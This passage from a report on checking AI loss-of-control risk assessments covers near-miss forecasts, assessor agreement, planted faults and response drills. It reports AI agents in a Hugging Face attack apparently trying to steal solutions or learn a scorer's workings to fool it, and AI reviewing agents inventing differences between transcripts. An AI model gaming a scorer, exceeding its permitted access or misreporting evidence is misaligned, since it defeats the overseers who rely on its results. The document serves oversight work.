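**Predictions of near misses** produce results much faster. If near misses occur in 30% of developer-quarters, six developers would have about seven a year, compared with one stress event roughly every 20 months. An assessor might predict a 40% chance that at least one agent will reach the internet without permission next quarter. The prediction should also state how thoroughly the developer will look for such incidents, because better monitoring could find more of them and make a good forecast seem wrong.

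METR's May forecast about rogue deployments gave no probability or exact date, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. METR could include both in later rounds. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second assessment exercise, from August to October 2026, so there are now two rounds to compare. Even good near-miss forecasts wouldn't prove that the assessor can predict disasters.

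**Agreement between independent assessors** needs no incidents at all. Two teams study the same developer separately and then compare ratings. Suppose they agree on 24 ratings out of 30, or 80%. If each team gives 20% low, 60% moderate and 20% high ratings, they would agree 44% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

**(0.80 − 0.44) ÷ (1 − 0.44) = 0.64**

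A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. A low value usually means that the definitions are vague or the teams saw different evidence. A high value is less informative, since two teams can make the same mistake.

The two investigations of the Hugging Face attack reached different conclusions about the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. If they are right, hiding the answers better wouldn't remove the motive. The disagreement is useful because it gives a later assessor a specific question to check.

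**Planted problems** can test the assessor, just as staged incidents test the developer's monitors. Before a round, someone both sides trust hides harmless faults, such as a switched-off monitor on an empty system or a false log entry, and then counts how many the assessor finds.

Two teams can also estimate how many real problems they both missed. If one finds 12 problems, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. Together they found 16, so they both missed about 4. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy problems.

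Planting errors would be especially useful where assessors rely on AI to read the evidence, as Wijk and colleagues did. Their agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the agents lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed. If they had inserted 50 transcripts with known misbehaviour, they could at least have measured how much of it the agents reported.

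**Response exercises** test what happens after a warning. Mehta proposes them for a warning system covering the whole industry, but one developer could run a smaller version now. An organiser might send the on-call staff ten realistic alerts over a quarter, five dangerous and five harmless. The organiser would record how many tests the staff stopped, how long they took, and whether the information reached someone with the authority to stop related work elsewhere. The harmless alerts are needed because staff who stopped every test would otherwise get a perfect score.

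On 27 June, OpenAI's tool raised an alert and its staff correctly traced the cause, but they let the evaluation continue. They would have passed a test of detection alone. A response exercise based on a similar alert could have exposed the weakness without involving another company. Staff will probably be more careful if they suspect an exercise, so the developer should tell them that exercises take place but not when.
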